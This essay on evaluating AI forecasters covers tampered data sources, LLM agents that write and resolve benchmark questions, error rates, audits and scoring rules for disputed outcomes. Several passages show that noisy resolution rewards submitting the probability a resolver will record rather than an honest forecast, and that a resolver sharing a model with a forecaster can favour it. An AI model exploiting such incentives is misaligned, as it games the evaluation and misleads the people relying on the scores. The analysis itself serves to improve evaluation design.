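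A source can be wrong without any tampering. During the broadcast of the 2026 World Cup final, a Fox sportscaster mistook Matt Damon for Brad Pitt, and several news organisations reported that Pitt was there. Kalshi's rules used some of those outlets to settle a market on who would attend, so Kalshi followed its rules and settled on Pitt attending. NPR reports that people who had correctly bet that he would not attend lost $287,866.

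Kalshi was in effect asking what certain outlets would report. Whether a forecaster should allow for tampering depends on whether the evaluator asks that kind of question or asks what actually happened.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions on whether a day's high will reach some unlikely temperature. The weather really gets that hot on one day, and on four others someone heats the sensor until it records that temperature. One AI system considers only the weather and answers 1% each time. Another adds four percentage points for tampering and answers 5%.

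| Forecast | Brier, what the sensor reports | Brier, what happened | Logarithmic, what the sensor reports | Logarithmic, what happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, ignoring tampering | 0.0491 | 0.0099 | −0.240 | −0.056 |
| 5%, allowing for tampering | 0.0475 | 0.0115 | −0.199 | −0.081 |

The 5% system's Brier score is better by 0.0016 if the questions are about the sensor, and worse by the same amount if they are about the weather. The gaps are much larger under the logarithmic score. Four tampered days in 100 is a high rate for most sources, but in Paris two of the 18 days in April before Polymarket changed stations were suspect.

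Asking what happened helps only if the organiser notices the tampering. If the organiser catches it on two of the four heated days and records the other two as Yes, there are three recorded Yes answers in 100, so the best constant forecast is 3% and the two systems both score 0.0295. Even when the question asks what happened, a forecaster still has to estimate how often tampering will go undetected.

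For most tests of AI forecasters, it is better to ask what happened than what the source reports, because the evaluator wants to know whether the system understands weather or war and cares little whether it can judge the security of an airport weather station. Asking what happened takes more work and judgment from the resolver. Asking what the source reports makes sense when someone depends on the reading itself, as an insurer does if its policies pay out on a station's data. It is also the fair basis for comparing a system with a market price.

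### Defences and their costs

Using several independent sources would have helped in Paris, where the neighbouring stations showed nothing unusual. If a question uses the median of three stations, a tamperer has to alter two of them. But sources can also differ without tampering. Stations a few kilometres apart can disagree by a degree, and a rule that two of three war maps must agree would have counted the Kupiansk railway as still in Ukrainian hands, whether or not it was. Sources can also look independent when they aren't. The outlets that placed Brad Pitt at the final were repeating one sportscaster's mistake, so a rule requiring three reports might have given the same wrong answer.

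Averages are harder to manipulate than single readings. A daily maximum depends on one moment, and the spike on 15 April raised it from 18.8°C to 21.9°C. If a sensor reads 5°C too high for half an hour, the 24-hour mean rises by only about 0.1°C. But a mean can't always replace a maximum, because someone planning for floods, for example, needs to know the river's peak level.

A waiting period works when the source corrects itself quickly. The false advance on Myrnohrad lasted less than a day, so a rule that the map must still show the capture 48 hours later would have produced the right answer. The same rule would probably have failed in Paris, where news of Météo-France's complaint came about a week after the second spike and more than two weeks after the first. A longer wait catches more errors but delays the score, and no practical wait is long enough for a criminal investigation to finish.

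The alternative is to score early and correct later, as Metaculus does when its staff find an error. The rules should set a deadline for corrections in advance and name who decides on them. The drawback is that published rankings may change. Promising to accept any later correction would also reward the kind of pressure that bettors put on Fabian. It is safer to accept a correction only if the source explains it or separate evidence supports it.

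An evaluator can also avoid questions where large bets depend on one instrument. The two Paris markets together attracted roughly $1.4 million, each more than double the usual volume, and all of that money depended on one sensor. Avoiding such questions would remove some of the benchmark's most convenient ones, since temperatures are objective, plentiful and known within a day. To lose fewer questions, the evaluator could keep the weather questions but use stations that nobody is betting on. Tamperers would then have nothing to gain, but the evaluator would have no market price to compare with the AI systems' forecasts.

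## Using AI models to write questions and decide outcomes

A benchmark needs many questions because each event either happens or doesn't, and it takes many outcomes to show whether 70% was a better forecast than 60%. Checking the outcomes by hand is slow. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, hired an expert forecaster to resolve 100 questions carefully. Even with help from AI, the expert took an average of 13 minutes per question, and up to 55 for the hardest. At that pace, one person would need about 325 hours, or eight working weeks, to resolve all 1,499 questions in the study.

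To save labour, earlier developers built questions from data published on a schedule, such as share prices and temperatures. Programs can settle these questions easily, but the questions cover only a few subjects and many of their outcomes are correlated. Bosse and colleagues at the company FutureSearch instead had AI agents write questions about current affairs and had other agents settle them.

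### From 2,500 texts to 1,499 questions

The FutureSearch pipeline starts from seeds, which are texts that suggest a subject. Bosse and colleagues used 2,000 news articles and 500 explanations of company revenue forecasts, one for each company in the S&P 500 share index. Without seeds, models tended to repeat themselves or choose subjects too broad for a precise question.

For each seed, an agent (a language model that can search the web over many steps) researches the subject and proposes up to seven rough questions. The research matters because models working from memory invented sources and asked about events that had already been ruled out, such as a 2025 launch for a space mission that had moved to 2026.

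A second agent turns each rough question into a full one, with definitions, dates and a source. Its instructions suggest replacing a vague event with something countable. For example, instead of defining a war between China and Taiwan, the agent can write a question about whether either side will fire more than ten missiles within 24 hours. It can also move a numerical threshold to the point where the answer is least certain.

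More agents then check the result. One judges whether research would improve a forecast. Another looks for ambiguity, such as undefined terms, a missing time zone, or a threshold that doesn't specify whether exactly 50% counts. It also estimates how likely ten people reading the same source would be to agree. A third tries to open the source and read its current value, on the reasoning that if it can't reach the page today, the resolver probably won't be able to later. A fourth makes a quick forecast to catch trivial questions, though Bosse and colleagues kept those because there were so few.

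A question had to get the top rating from each of the first three checkers. Of 14,073 questions, 1,499 (11%) remained after these checks and the removal of duplicates. Outside experts then rated a sample. They accepted 75.2%, called 16.8% resolvable but trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

A forecaster could exploit a pattern in the surviving questions. When a question asked whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within about three months, the answer was almost always No. Overall, 71% of the questions resolved No.

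### Predicting disputes from the wording

Evaluators who borrow questions from Polymarket may not be able to use a similar check to remove the ones that traders will later dispute. When Wen and colleagues asked language models to predict disputes from the market rules alone, the models did little better than guessing. The best one was 57% accurate and caught only 34% of the disputed markets.

Mahrous (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, had more success with a statistical model trained on 529,408 Polymarket markets to estimate dispute risk from their topic, wording, source and planned duration. In random pairs of one disputed and one undisputed market, the model ranked the disputed one as riskier 78% of the time.

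That is still of little use for picking out individual questions, because traders had disputed only 0.31% of the markets in the sample. This is below the roughly 1% of proposals in Nechepurenko's blockchain data, perhaps because Mahrous relied on Polymarket's own feed. Reviewing the riskiest 5% of markets would find 27% of the disputes, so in a benchmark of 1,500 questions, somebody would have to read 75 to find about one that traders went on to dispute.

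The type of source made a large difference.

| What settles the market | Share disputed |
|---|---|
| A price feed on the blockchain | 0.08% |
| An official sports result | 0.15% |
| A financial data feed | 0.26% |
| Only the market's own description | 0.66% |
| No identifiable source | 1.01% |
| Whether a person or outlet mentions a keyword | 1.64% |
| Entertainment references such as box-office trackers | 3.79% |

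The last figure rests on only 18 disputes. Mahrous also compared disputed markets with undisputed ones matched by topic, quarter and type of source. Each extra school grade of reading difficulty in the rules was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute. Markets with a clause for edge cases had 3.8 times the odds of those without one, but among markets with such clauses, fuller coverage was associated with lower odds. Mahrous attributes the higher odds to writers adding these clauses when they expect trouble, so the 3.8 figure is not a reason for question writers to leave them out.

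### Three agents and a tiebreaker

In January 2026, Bosse and colleagues had three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro look up the answer to each question. Two had identical prompts and the third had a different one. If all three agreed, their answer became the recorded outcome. They disagreed on 131 questions (8.7%), and a fourth agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, decided those. When two of the Gemini agents agreed, the fourth agent chose their answer 74% of the time.

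In a random sample of 100 questions, the expert found four errors. One Yes should have been No, one No should have been Yes, and two questions should have been annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate the procedure's error rate at 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. Their estimate is above 4% because they assumed beforehand that every error rate was equally likely, which has the same effect as adding one error and one correct answer to the count (5 out of 102). Across 1,499 questions, that means about 73 wrong outcomes, and plausibly anywhere from 24 to 147.

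The expert thought that three of the 100 questions should be annulled, which gives an estimated annulment rate of 3.9%. Bosse and colleagues compare this with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus and conclude that their system matches or exceeds human-curated quality. There is reasonable evidence that it matches that quality but only thin evidence that it exceeds it, since the interval around the estimate, 1.1% to 8.4%, includes the Metaculus rate. The FutureSearch questions also all resolved within about three months of being written, while many Metaculus questions stay open for years, which gives sources more time to disappear. The Metaculus rate also varies a lot. In the spring 2026 bot tournament, it was 1% for one group of questions and 13% for the other.

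### Why the resolver rarely annuls

The automated resolver annulled five of the 1,499 questions, but would have annulled about 45 at the expert's rate. All five annulments came from the Claude tiebreaker, and the Gemini agents alone would have annulled none.

Bosse and colleagues attribute this to Gemini 3 Pro's tendency to accept snippets from search results without checking whether the criteria allow the source. One question was whether the US transport department would list any new road-safety grants on its website between 15 October and 31 December 2025. Gemini resolved it based on a "last updated" date inside that period on the current page. Depending on the prompt, Claude either determined that it could not verify the answer or found archived copies of the page from the right dates.

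The form of the task may also have contributed. Under the published prompt, the agent must resolve the question "to YES or NO", and the answer field accepts only True or False. Annulment comes up only in the part of the prompt where the agent must defend its answer and list weaknesses in its argument.

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) had eight models write 293 questions each and let the resolver, Claude Sonnet 4.6, declare any of them unresolvable. It did so for between 5% and 14% of questions, depending on which model had written them. A higher rate was to be expected, because the questions had not gone through FutureSearch's checks and the resolver had only a news archive to work from. When people checked about 20 questions per model, the resolver's Yes or No answers were correct 96.9% of the time.

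Dai and colleagues also sorted 50 of the unresolvable questions by cause. In half, the data was missing or too hard to reach. In 18%, the event or the data release fell outside the question's dates. In 32%, nobody could reliably observe the answer. One of these asked whether at least two women would appear on the cover of *TIME* in a given period. Although two covers are enough to confirm a Yes, confirming a No requires checking every cover from that period.

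Automated resolvers are weakest on this last kind of question. Bosse and colleagues give the example of whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they found no news of the additions and took that as evidence that there were none. The answer was in a database, and most agents struggle with search forms, pages that load only after a click, and long PDF files. Similarly, if the flood agency's website were down and no newspaper had mentioned the River Osk, an agent might enter No when the rules called for a backup source or annulment.

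### Several models, with or without debate

In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) tested whether several different models settle questions better than one. The test used 1,189 Kalshi questions that closed in May 2025 or later, and one model each from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta. A search tool collected up to ten pages per question, and all three models read the same pages. Each model gave a Yes or No answer with a confidence level. An answer counted as correct if it matched the outcome Kalshi recorded.

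The best single model was right 82.4% of the time, a majority vote 82.9%, and a vote weighted by confidence 83.4%. If the models had made their mistakes independently, a majority of three would have been right about 91% of the time, but they were often wrong together. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was also wrong 77% of the time.

One reason is that the shared pages did not always contain the answer. A question about whether the S&P 500 would rise above 6,699.99 came with ten pages of forecasts from 2023 and 2024 but no actual prices. All three models answered No, but the index had passed that level. Accuracy was 93% on sports questions, 66% on cryptocurrency and 58% on companies. Kota suggests sending price questions to a price database.

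Kota also let the models see each other's answers and arguments and then revise their own. Accuracy in this version was only 76.1%, which Kota attributes to persuasive but wrong arguments. The data doesn't support that explanation well. The models changed their answers only 88 times, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. The gap also existed before any debate. When the three models agreed in the first round, they were right 80% of the time, compared with 88% for unanimous answers in the version without debate, although both versions were supposed to work the same way up to that point. Something else probably differed between the two runs, so it is fair to conclude that debate didn't help, but not that it caused the drop.

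### When to hand a question to a person

Evaluators can use agreement and confidence together to judge which answers to trust. Kota divided the questions at the median confidence, 0.91.

| Models' answers | Average confidence | Questions | Matched Kalshi's outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | High | 563 | 97.9% |
| All three agree | Low | 415 | 75.4% |
| Two against one | High | 46 | 56.5% |
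| Two against one | Low | 165 | 58.2% |

Kota's strictest rule accepts only the answers in the top row, which cover 47% of the questions, and sends the other 626 to people. Checking those at 13 minutes each would take about 136 hours, compared with 258 hours for checking every question. About 12 of the accepted answers would be wrong. A looser rule that accepts every unanimous answer leaves people only 211 questions to check, but lets through about 114 wrong answers.

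Kota picked the cut-off using the same questions that measured its accuracy, so its accuracy on new questions would probably be somewhat lower. The models also had no way to say that the evidence was insufficient. Kota proposes adding that option, so that two abstentions and a Yes would go to a person instead of counting as a Yes.

UMA describes a bot that answers Polymarket questions alongside the human proposers without putting money at risk. Kota says the bot can answer "too early" and gives two figures for its accuracy, about 90% and about 78%.

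### Agreement with a recorded outcome

Wen and colleagues tested five models with web access as resolvers on harder cases, 259 Polymarket markets that traders had disputed and that had since settled. They asked each model about each market three times and took its most common answer. DeepSeek V3.1 matched the final outcome in 232 markets, or 89.58%. Qwen Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were close behind, and the weakest model matched 71.43%.

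Many of these markets probably never had a binding vote, so the 90% figure shouldn't be read as accuracy on contested votes. Wen and colleagues describe a typical history as a proposal, a dispute, a second proposal and a resolution, with no second dispute to trigger a binding vote. Many of the original disputes were probably about proposals made too early, and the answer may have been easy to find once the event was over. Wen and colleagues don't report how often a resolver that always answered No would have matched.

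When voters decided the outcome, a model that agrees with them may be repeating their mistake. Suppose 13 of the 259 recorded outcomes (5%) were wrong. If the best model agreed with all 13, its true accuracy would be 84.6%. If it disagreed with all 13, its true accuracy would be 94.6%. To estimate its true accuracy, somebody would have to read the rules and the evidence independently, at least for the 27 markets where the model and the recorded outcome differed and for a sample of the others.

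The models may also have seen the rulings. Wen and colleagues instructed them in the prompt to search only for information from before the decision, but search tools often return later pages anyway. Later evidence about the event itself does no harm, because a resolver is allowed to look up what happened. But a news report that the token holders had voted No on Zelensky's suit would let a model copy the ruling, so the test would no longer measure its judgment.

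Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* describes a similar test, using a single-model resolver on 1,660 Polymarket outcomes. Kota reports that the resolver matched 89.3% of outcomes overall, 99.7% in sports and 84.3% in politics. Each market had more than $100,000 in trading volume, and Kota points out that such events get more coverage than most. Chainlink also did not exclude events that might have appeared in the model's training data.

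### A resolver related to the forecaster

In the FutureSearch study, Gemini 3 Pro was both the main resolver and the best forecaster. Its Brier score was 0.134, compared with 0.149 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 0.179 for the weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A resolver and a forecaster built on the same model may interpret an unclear rule the same way. For example, if Gemini interprets "announce" to include a leaked plan, it may forecast a high probability of an announcement and later record a Yes that a careful person would not. The forecaster then gains points from the resolver's mistake. In the extreme case, where Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 are confident in opposite directions on those questions, wrong outcomes on 1% of all questions would be enough to produce the whole gap between them.

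There is no direct evidence that the resolver favoured Google's models. GPT-5 and its smaller version both outscored the two older Gemini models, so the resolver did not favour all of Google's models. Bosse and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro came first in all 10,000 random resamplings of the questions, but resampling cannot detect this problem because every resample contains the same recorded outcomes. An evaluator can check for it by settling the questions again with a model from a company that has no entrant in the comparison and seeing whether the ranking changes. The correlated errors Kota found suggest that this would reduce the problem but not remove it.

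### Auditing the outcomes

An audit has to estimate how many recorded outcomes are wrong and also find as many of them as possible. A random sample is good for the estimate. The FutureSearch check of 100 questions took roughly 22 hours and left a wide interval for the error rate. Checking 400 questions with the same share of errors would narrow the interval to roughly 2.5% to 6.5% and take about 87 hours.

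A sample of the questions on which the agents disagreed is better for finding errors. In Kota's data, the majority answer was wrong on 42% of these questions. But such a sample is a poor guide to the overall error rate, and it misses any mistake that all the agents share. In Kota's data, 114 of the roughly 203 wrong majority answers were unanimous, so a person who read only the split questions would have missed more than half of them.

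An evaluator can combine the two. Suppose a benchmark has 1,499 questions and the agents disagree on 131, as in the FutureSearch study. A person reads all 131 and corrects the errors, then reads a random 200 of the 1,368 unanimous ones and finds four more errors. At that 2% error rate, about 23 wrong outcomes probably remain among the 1,168 unread questions, though the number could plausibly be 10 to 60. The reading takes about 72 hours, compared with 325 for all 1,499 questions.

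The person auditing an outcome should decide it before seeing the agents' answer or reasoning. Kota cites earlier work in which people given an AI's explanation became more likely to accept its recommendation, whether or not it was correct. The person should also be able to answer "annul", because an audit that allowed only Yes or No would have missed half of the errors that FutureSearch's expert found.

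The FutureSearch prompt makes each agent list its links and every search it ran. To help find questions that should have been annulled, a program can use these lists to flag outcomes for which no agent opened the source named in the criteria. The flagged outcomes are worth reviewing even if the agents agreed, especially when they answered No because they found nothing.

An evaluator can also plant questions that have no valid answer, such as one about the River Osk that names a gauge the flood agency has never operated. If the resolver enters No for 15 out of 20 such questions, it is treating missing data as evidence that nothing happened, and the evaluator should have a person review the other No outcomes that rest on an absence of news. The evaluator can easily reuse the planted questions each time the resolver switches to a new model, since the error rate may change.

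## Scoring forecasters when some outcomes are in doubt

Even after an audit, a benchmark will contain some undetected wrong outcomes and some disputed ones. An evaluator can estimate the effect of the undetected errors with simple algebra and a rough estimate of their frequency. For the disputed questions, the evaluator has to choose how to score them, and that choice can determine which system ranks first.

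Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, and ten of them ended in a serious dispute. On the other 190, System A has an average Brier score of 0.120 and System B has 0.124, so A is slightly ahead. A is also more confident. On each of the ten disputed questions, A gave Yes a probability of 0.1 and B gave it 0.4.

### What random errors do to the Brier score

Suppose the resolver enters the wrong answer on a random share e of the 190 undisputed questions. Let s be the true score of a forecast p, meaning the score it would get with the right outcome. The two possible scores for p are (1 − p)² and p², so a wrong entry replaces s with p² + (1 − p)² − s. The expected recorded score is

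(1 − e)s + e(p² + (1 − p)² − s) = (1 − 2e)s + e(p² + (1 − p)²).

The factor 1 − 2e shrinks the true differences between forecasters. If 5% of outcomes are wrong, a true gap of 0.010 becomes 0.009. The rest of the formula, e(p² + (1 − p)²), penalizes confidence. It is smallest for a forecast of 0.5 and twice as large for a forecast of 0 or 1. The table shows the effect on a question whose right answer is Yes.

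| Forecast of Yes | True Brier score | Expected recorded score if 5% of outcomes are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1600 | 0.1700 |
| 0.9 | 0.0100 | 0.0500 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0491 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.0500 |

A forecaster who moves from 0.9 to 0.99 should gain about 0.01 and instead gains about 0.001. Complete certainty scores no better than 0.9.

The penalty can also reverse a ranking. Suppose two systems forecast many events that each have a 99% chance of happening, and one gives every event 0.99 while the other gives every event 0.95. If all outcomes are recorded correctly, the first system has the better expected score, 0.0099 against 0.0115. If 5% are recorded wrongly, the second does better, with 0.0556 against 0.0579.

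When a resolver makes random errors, forecasters score best by predicting what the resolver will enter. If an event has probability π and the error rate is e, the resolver enters Yes with probability e + (1 − 2e)π. For a 99% event and a 5% error rate, that is 0.941, so a forecaster who submits 0.941 scores better on average than one who submits an honest 0.99.

The logarithmic score gives forecasters the same incentive. Paleka and colleagues work through a case in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the resolver flips 5% of outcomes. A forecaster who reports the true probabilities has an average penalty of 0.550. Limiting those forecasts to between 9% and 91% lowers the penalty to 0.545, although it discards information. Forecasting the probability that the resolver will record a yes lowers it further, to about 0.543.

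A wrong outcome affects every forecaster at once, so part of its effect cancels in a comparison. If two systems submit a and b, flipping the outcome changes the gap between their scores by exactly 2 × |a − b|, which is zero when they agree. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark on the speed and memory use of code, similarly reports that very few pairs of models changed order even when about 15% of the answers in the key were corrupted. Treating these errors as independent across models overstated the uncertainty of the gap between two models' scores by a factor of two to three.

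### Correcting for a known error rate

An evaluator who knows the error rate can remove its average effect. The standard method comes from Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), who wanted to train classifiers on mislabelled data. They assume that each label flips independently, with a known probability. Applied to forecasts, the corrected score is

((1 − e) × score under the recorded outcome − e × score under the opposite outcome) ÷ (1 − 2e).

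For a forecast of 0.9 and an error rate of 5%, the corrected score is −0.034 if the recorded outcome is Yes and 0.854 if it is No. A negative score is valid because the corrected score matches the true score on average. If the true answer is Yes, the resolver records Yes 95% of the time, so the corrected score averages 0.95 × (−0.034) + 0.05 × 0.854, or 0.01, which is the true score.

To correct a whole benchmark, the evaluator can take the average recorded score, subtract e times the average of p² + (1 − p)², and divide the result by 1 − 2e.

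The method allows for the possibility that resolvers miss a real Yes more often than they record a false one. Let m be the share of true Yes answers recorded as No, and f the share of true No answers recorded as Yes. For a recorded Yes, the corrected score is ((1 − f) × score under Yes − m × score under No) ÷ (1 − m − f). For a recorded No, it is ((1 − m) × score under No − f × score under Yes) ÷ (1 − m − f).

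*Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) applies the correction to proper scoring rules and proves that it makes honest reporting about the event the best strategy again. The corrected scores are noisier because dividing by 1 − 2e widens the gap between a forecast's two possible scores. A 5% error rate widens it by 11%, and a 25% error rate doubles it.

The proof requires a score with an upper limit, which the logarithmic score lacks. For that score, the evaluator can instead change the forecast p to e + (1 − 2e)p, where e is the error rate, before scoring it against the recorded outcome. At a 5% error rate, 0.9 becomes 0.86 and 1.0 becomes 0.95, so no wrong entry can produce an infinite penalty. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) gives the general result that a proper score stays proper after this adjustment. It also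 warns that forecasters may still rank in the wrong order if the outcomes used to score them contain different amounts of error. This could happen if an evaluator scores one system mostly on share prices and another mostly on diplomacy.

Meteorologists have worked on the same problem because rain gauges and thermometers also have measurement errors. *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models* (Naveau and Bessac, 2018) proposes scores that account for these errors. Ad hoc adjustments are risky, though. *Properization* (2018) shows that one published adjustment to a popular score for numerical forecasts was not proper, and derives a proper version.

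### Finding the error rate

Evaluators seldom know the error rate, which *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls the bottleneck for methods of this kind. Even checking a sample leaves a wide range. FutureSearch, for example, estimated 4.9%, with a range of 1.6% to 9.8%. The corrected scores depend heavily on which figure is right. Suppose that p² + (1 − p)² averages 0.80 for System A on the 190 questions and 0.72 for System B, which is less confident.

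| Assumed error rate | A, corrected | B, corrected | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.120 | 0.124 | 0.004 |
| 1.6% | 0.111 | 0.116 | 0.005 |
| 4.9% | 0.090 | 0.098 | 0.009 |
| 9.8% | 0.052 | 0.066 | 0.015 |

A stays ahead here, but the size of its lead depends mostly on the assumed error rate. If the recorded averages had been reversed, with 0.124 for A and 0.120 for B, B would be ahead at any assumed rate below 5% and A at any rate above it. The assumed rate matters because the correction attributes some of a confident forecaster's bad scores to resolver errors. If the assumed rate is too high, the correction rewards overconfidence. An evaluator should therefore publish the uncorrected scores as the main result, along with corrected scores for several error rates.

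Liu and Chen also show how to estimate the error rates without knowing any true answers. Several judges answer the same questions, and the evaluator counts how often one judge says Yes, how often two judges both say Yes, and how often three do. The evaluator can calculate the error rates from these three frequencies if they know whether more than half of the true answers are No. On data from a forecasting competition, scores calculated this way came close to the participants' true average Brier scores.

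The method assumes that judges make mistakes independently, but AI resolvers don't. Suppose two judges are each wrong 10% of the time and share 77% of their errors, the overlap Kota found between two models. They disagree on only 4.6% of questions, and an evaluator who assumed independence would conclude from this that each judge is wrong about 2.4% of the time. For AI resolvers, having a person check a random sample is slower but much safer.

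### When the errors are not random

The correction also fails if errors are more common on some questions than others and the error rates don't reflect this. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) shows that the evaluator would then need a separate error rate for every question.

Errors in forecasting data probably cluster on surprising or heavily bet questions, where tampering is most profitable, as Liu and colleagues point out. But an automated resolver may also miss an event that got little news coverage and record the outcome as No.

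Suppose nine of the 190 undisputed outcomes are wrong, and on all nine A gave Yes a probability of 0.02 and B gave it 0.2. If tamperers forced nine false Yes entries, the recorded scores penalize A far too heavily. With the right outcomes, A would average 0.075 and B 0.096, so A would lead by 0.021. If the resolver instead missed nine events that did happen, A escaped a heavy penalty. With the right outcomes, A would average 0.165 and B 0.152, so B would lead.

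With an error rate of nine in 190, the correction puts A ahead by 0.009 in both cases. In the tampering case it recovers less than half of A's true lead, and in the other it widens a lead that A should not have. Separate rates for missed and invented Yes answers would help if the resolver missed all kinds of events equally often, but not much if it mainly missed obscure ones, because forecasters also tend to think obscure events unlikely. To catch clusters of errors like these, the evaluator can recheck the outcomes that gave the leading systems their worst scores, along with a sample of the confident forecasts recorded as right.

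### Four ways to treat a disputed question

For the ten disputed questions, the evaluator can accept the official rulings, annul the questions, ask a new panel to decide them, or score each one against a soft outcome, meaning a probability that it should count as Yes.

Suppose the official rulings were Yes on two questions and No on eight. The evaluator also asks five judges to read the rules and the evidence for each question and vote. One question gets five Yes votes, one gets four, two get three each, three get one each, and three get none. The majority votes Yes on four questions. Each question's soft outcome is the share of judges who voted Yes, and these shares add up to 3.6.

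| Policy | A's average | B's average | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the rulings (two Yes) | 0.1225 | 0.1278 | A by 0.0053 |
| Annul all ten | 0.1200 | 0.1240 | A by 0.0040 |
| Panel majority (four Yes) | 0.1305 | 0.1298 | B by 0.0007 |
| Soft outcomes (3.6 in total) | 0.1289 | 0.1294 | A by 0.0005 |

**Accepting the ruling** takes the least work and leaves the evaluator no room to favour anyone. It also allows a fair comparison with a market price. But it keeps mistaken rulings, such as the vote on Ukraine's mineral deal, and on disputed questions it tests whether a system can predict how people will vote.

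**Asking a new panel** works best when the evidence can settle the question. The judges should not see the forecasts, each other's votes or, if possible, the official ruling. FutureSearch's expert needed 13 minutes per question, so at that pace five judges would need about 11 hours in total for ten questions. If each judge is right 80% of the time and they make mistakes independently, a majority of five is right 94% of the time, but five judges are no better than one if they all rely on the same misleading news report.

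The result can also depend on who sits on the panel. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) cites work on medical imaging contests in which the rankings changed with the choice of experts and how their answers were combined. It argues that forcing a single answer on cases where experts disagree is unfair to systems that express uncertainty.

A majority vote treats three votes out of five the same as five out of five. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) makes this point about listeners who disagree over the emotion in a voice, and notes that the system with the better score against the majority answer need not be the one that best fits the listeners' votes. Similarly, in the table, B scores better against the panel's majority answers, but A scores slightly better against the votes themselves.

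**Using a soft outcome** keeps that information. If r is the probability that a question should count as Yes, the expected Brier score of a forecast a is r(1 − a)² + (1 − r)a². Subtracting the same expression for a forecast b leaves

(a − b)(a + b − 2r).

The evaluator therefore needs only r to rank two forecasters on a disputed question, and doesn't have to decide the answer. For A's forecast of 0.1 and B's of 0.4, the difference is −0.3 × (0.5 − 2r), so A does better if r is below 0.25 and worse if it is above. Because A is ahead on the other 190 questions, B needs an average r above about 0.38 on the disputed ten to take the overall lead.

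Researchers who work with disagreeing annotators often use the squared distance (p − r)² instead, as *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) does. It is lower than the expected score by r(1 − r), whatever the forecast, so the gap between two forecasters on the same questions is the same in both versions. The evaluator should still use one version throughout, because averages from different versions are not comparable. Averages are also not comparable between systems that answered different questions.

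Any error in r carries over into the result. If the panel's r is too high by 0.1 on all ten questions, the overall comparison shifts by 0.003 in B's favour, which is six times A's lead in the last row of the table. But r doesn't have to be exact on every question. Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021), in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, prove that for the squared error and related scores, replacing the true outcome with a stand-in leaves the expected gap between two forecasts unchanged, as long as nobody could have predicted the direction of the stand-in's errors. They also show that a more precise stand-in makes real differences easier to detect. For American economic growth, which statisticians can only estimate, they found stronger evidence that recent forecasts beat older ones when they used a measure combining two sources. A larger panel should help an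 evaluator in the same way, provided it is unbiased.

Soft outcomes work well for disputes over what a word means, such as the one over whether Zelensky wore a suit. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that experts often keep disagreeing because the concept itself is ambiguous, so a single answer would misrepresent it. Soft outcomes also work when the facts are lost, as with the number of soldiers who entered Kyiv. On Manifold, a prediction site that lets the author of a question settle it, the post *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* recommends settling an ambiguous question at, for example, 75% Yes instead of cancelling it.

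When an outcome is in doubt, the share of a panel that judges it Yes is better than one person's estimate of 75%, which is easy to dispute. Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock (2016), in *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets*, designed a market that pays each contract the fraction of judges who report Yes. Every question then has an outcome, even if it is badly worded. One dishonest judge among m can change the payment by at most 1/m, while under a majority rule a single vote can sometimes change it from zero to the full dollar.

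Freeman and colleagues acknowledge that traders in such a market are betting on the judges' reports rather than the event. Forecasters scored against the panel also have an incentive to predict the reports. Suppose a forecaster thinks each of five judges has a 60% chance of voting Yes, independently of the others. The best forecast is 0.60 if the evaluator uses the share of votes and 0.68 if the evaluator uses the majority, because a majority is more likely than any single vote to go the favoured way.

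### Why annulment is not neutral

Annulling a disputed question can affect who leads, even though it looks cautious because nobody gains or loses points on it. In the example, it gives A the lead and removes ten questions on which B's caution may have been justified.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), a study of image recognition, shows how much the dropped items can matter. It compared 34 models on a large collection of labelled photographs. Removing the mislabelled photographs left the ranking unchanged. But on the mislabelled photographs alone, correcting the labels changed the ranking drastically, and smaller models then tended to beat larger ones.

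Annulment also affects what forecasters should submit. If the evaluator annuls only questions that would otherwise have been No, an honest forecast loses to an exaggerated one, as in Metaculus' question about losses on prediction markets. A weaker link between the outcome and annulment can also make honest forecasts score worse. Suppose an event has a 30% chance, and the evaluator annuls half of the cases in which it happens, because they are messy, and none of the others. Of every 100 such questions, 15 count as Yes and 70 as No, so the best forecast is 15 ÷ 85, or about 18%. An honest 30% scores 0.015 worse on average per scored question, almost four times the gap between A and B on the 190.

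*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates the general problem with a simulation of 10,000 numerical outcomes. One forecaster makes the best possible use of the available information, and another deliberately predicts far too high every time. Over all the outcomes, the good forecaster's average squared error is 0.67 and the extreme one's is 6.96. Over only the largest 5% of outcomes, the errors are 2.12 and 1.61, so the extreme forecaster scores better. Similarly, after a disaster, people praise whoever always predicted one.

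The problem comes from selecting questions by their outcomes. Lerch and colleagues show that grouping questions by forecast does not cause it, and *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends such grouping for checking calibration. Annulment is also harmless if, given what forecasters could know, it is as likely when the answer is Yes as when it is No. This condition holds when an organiser notices a contradiction in the criteria while the question is open and would annul the question whatever happens.

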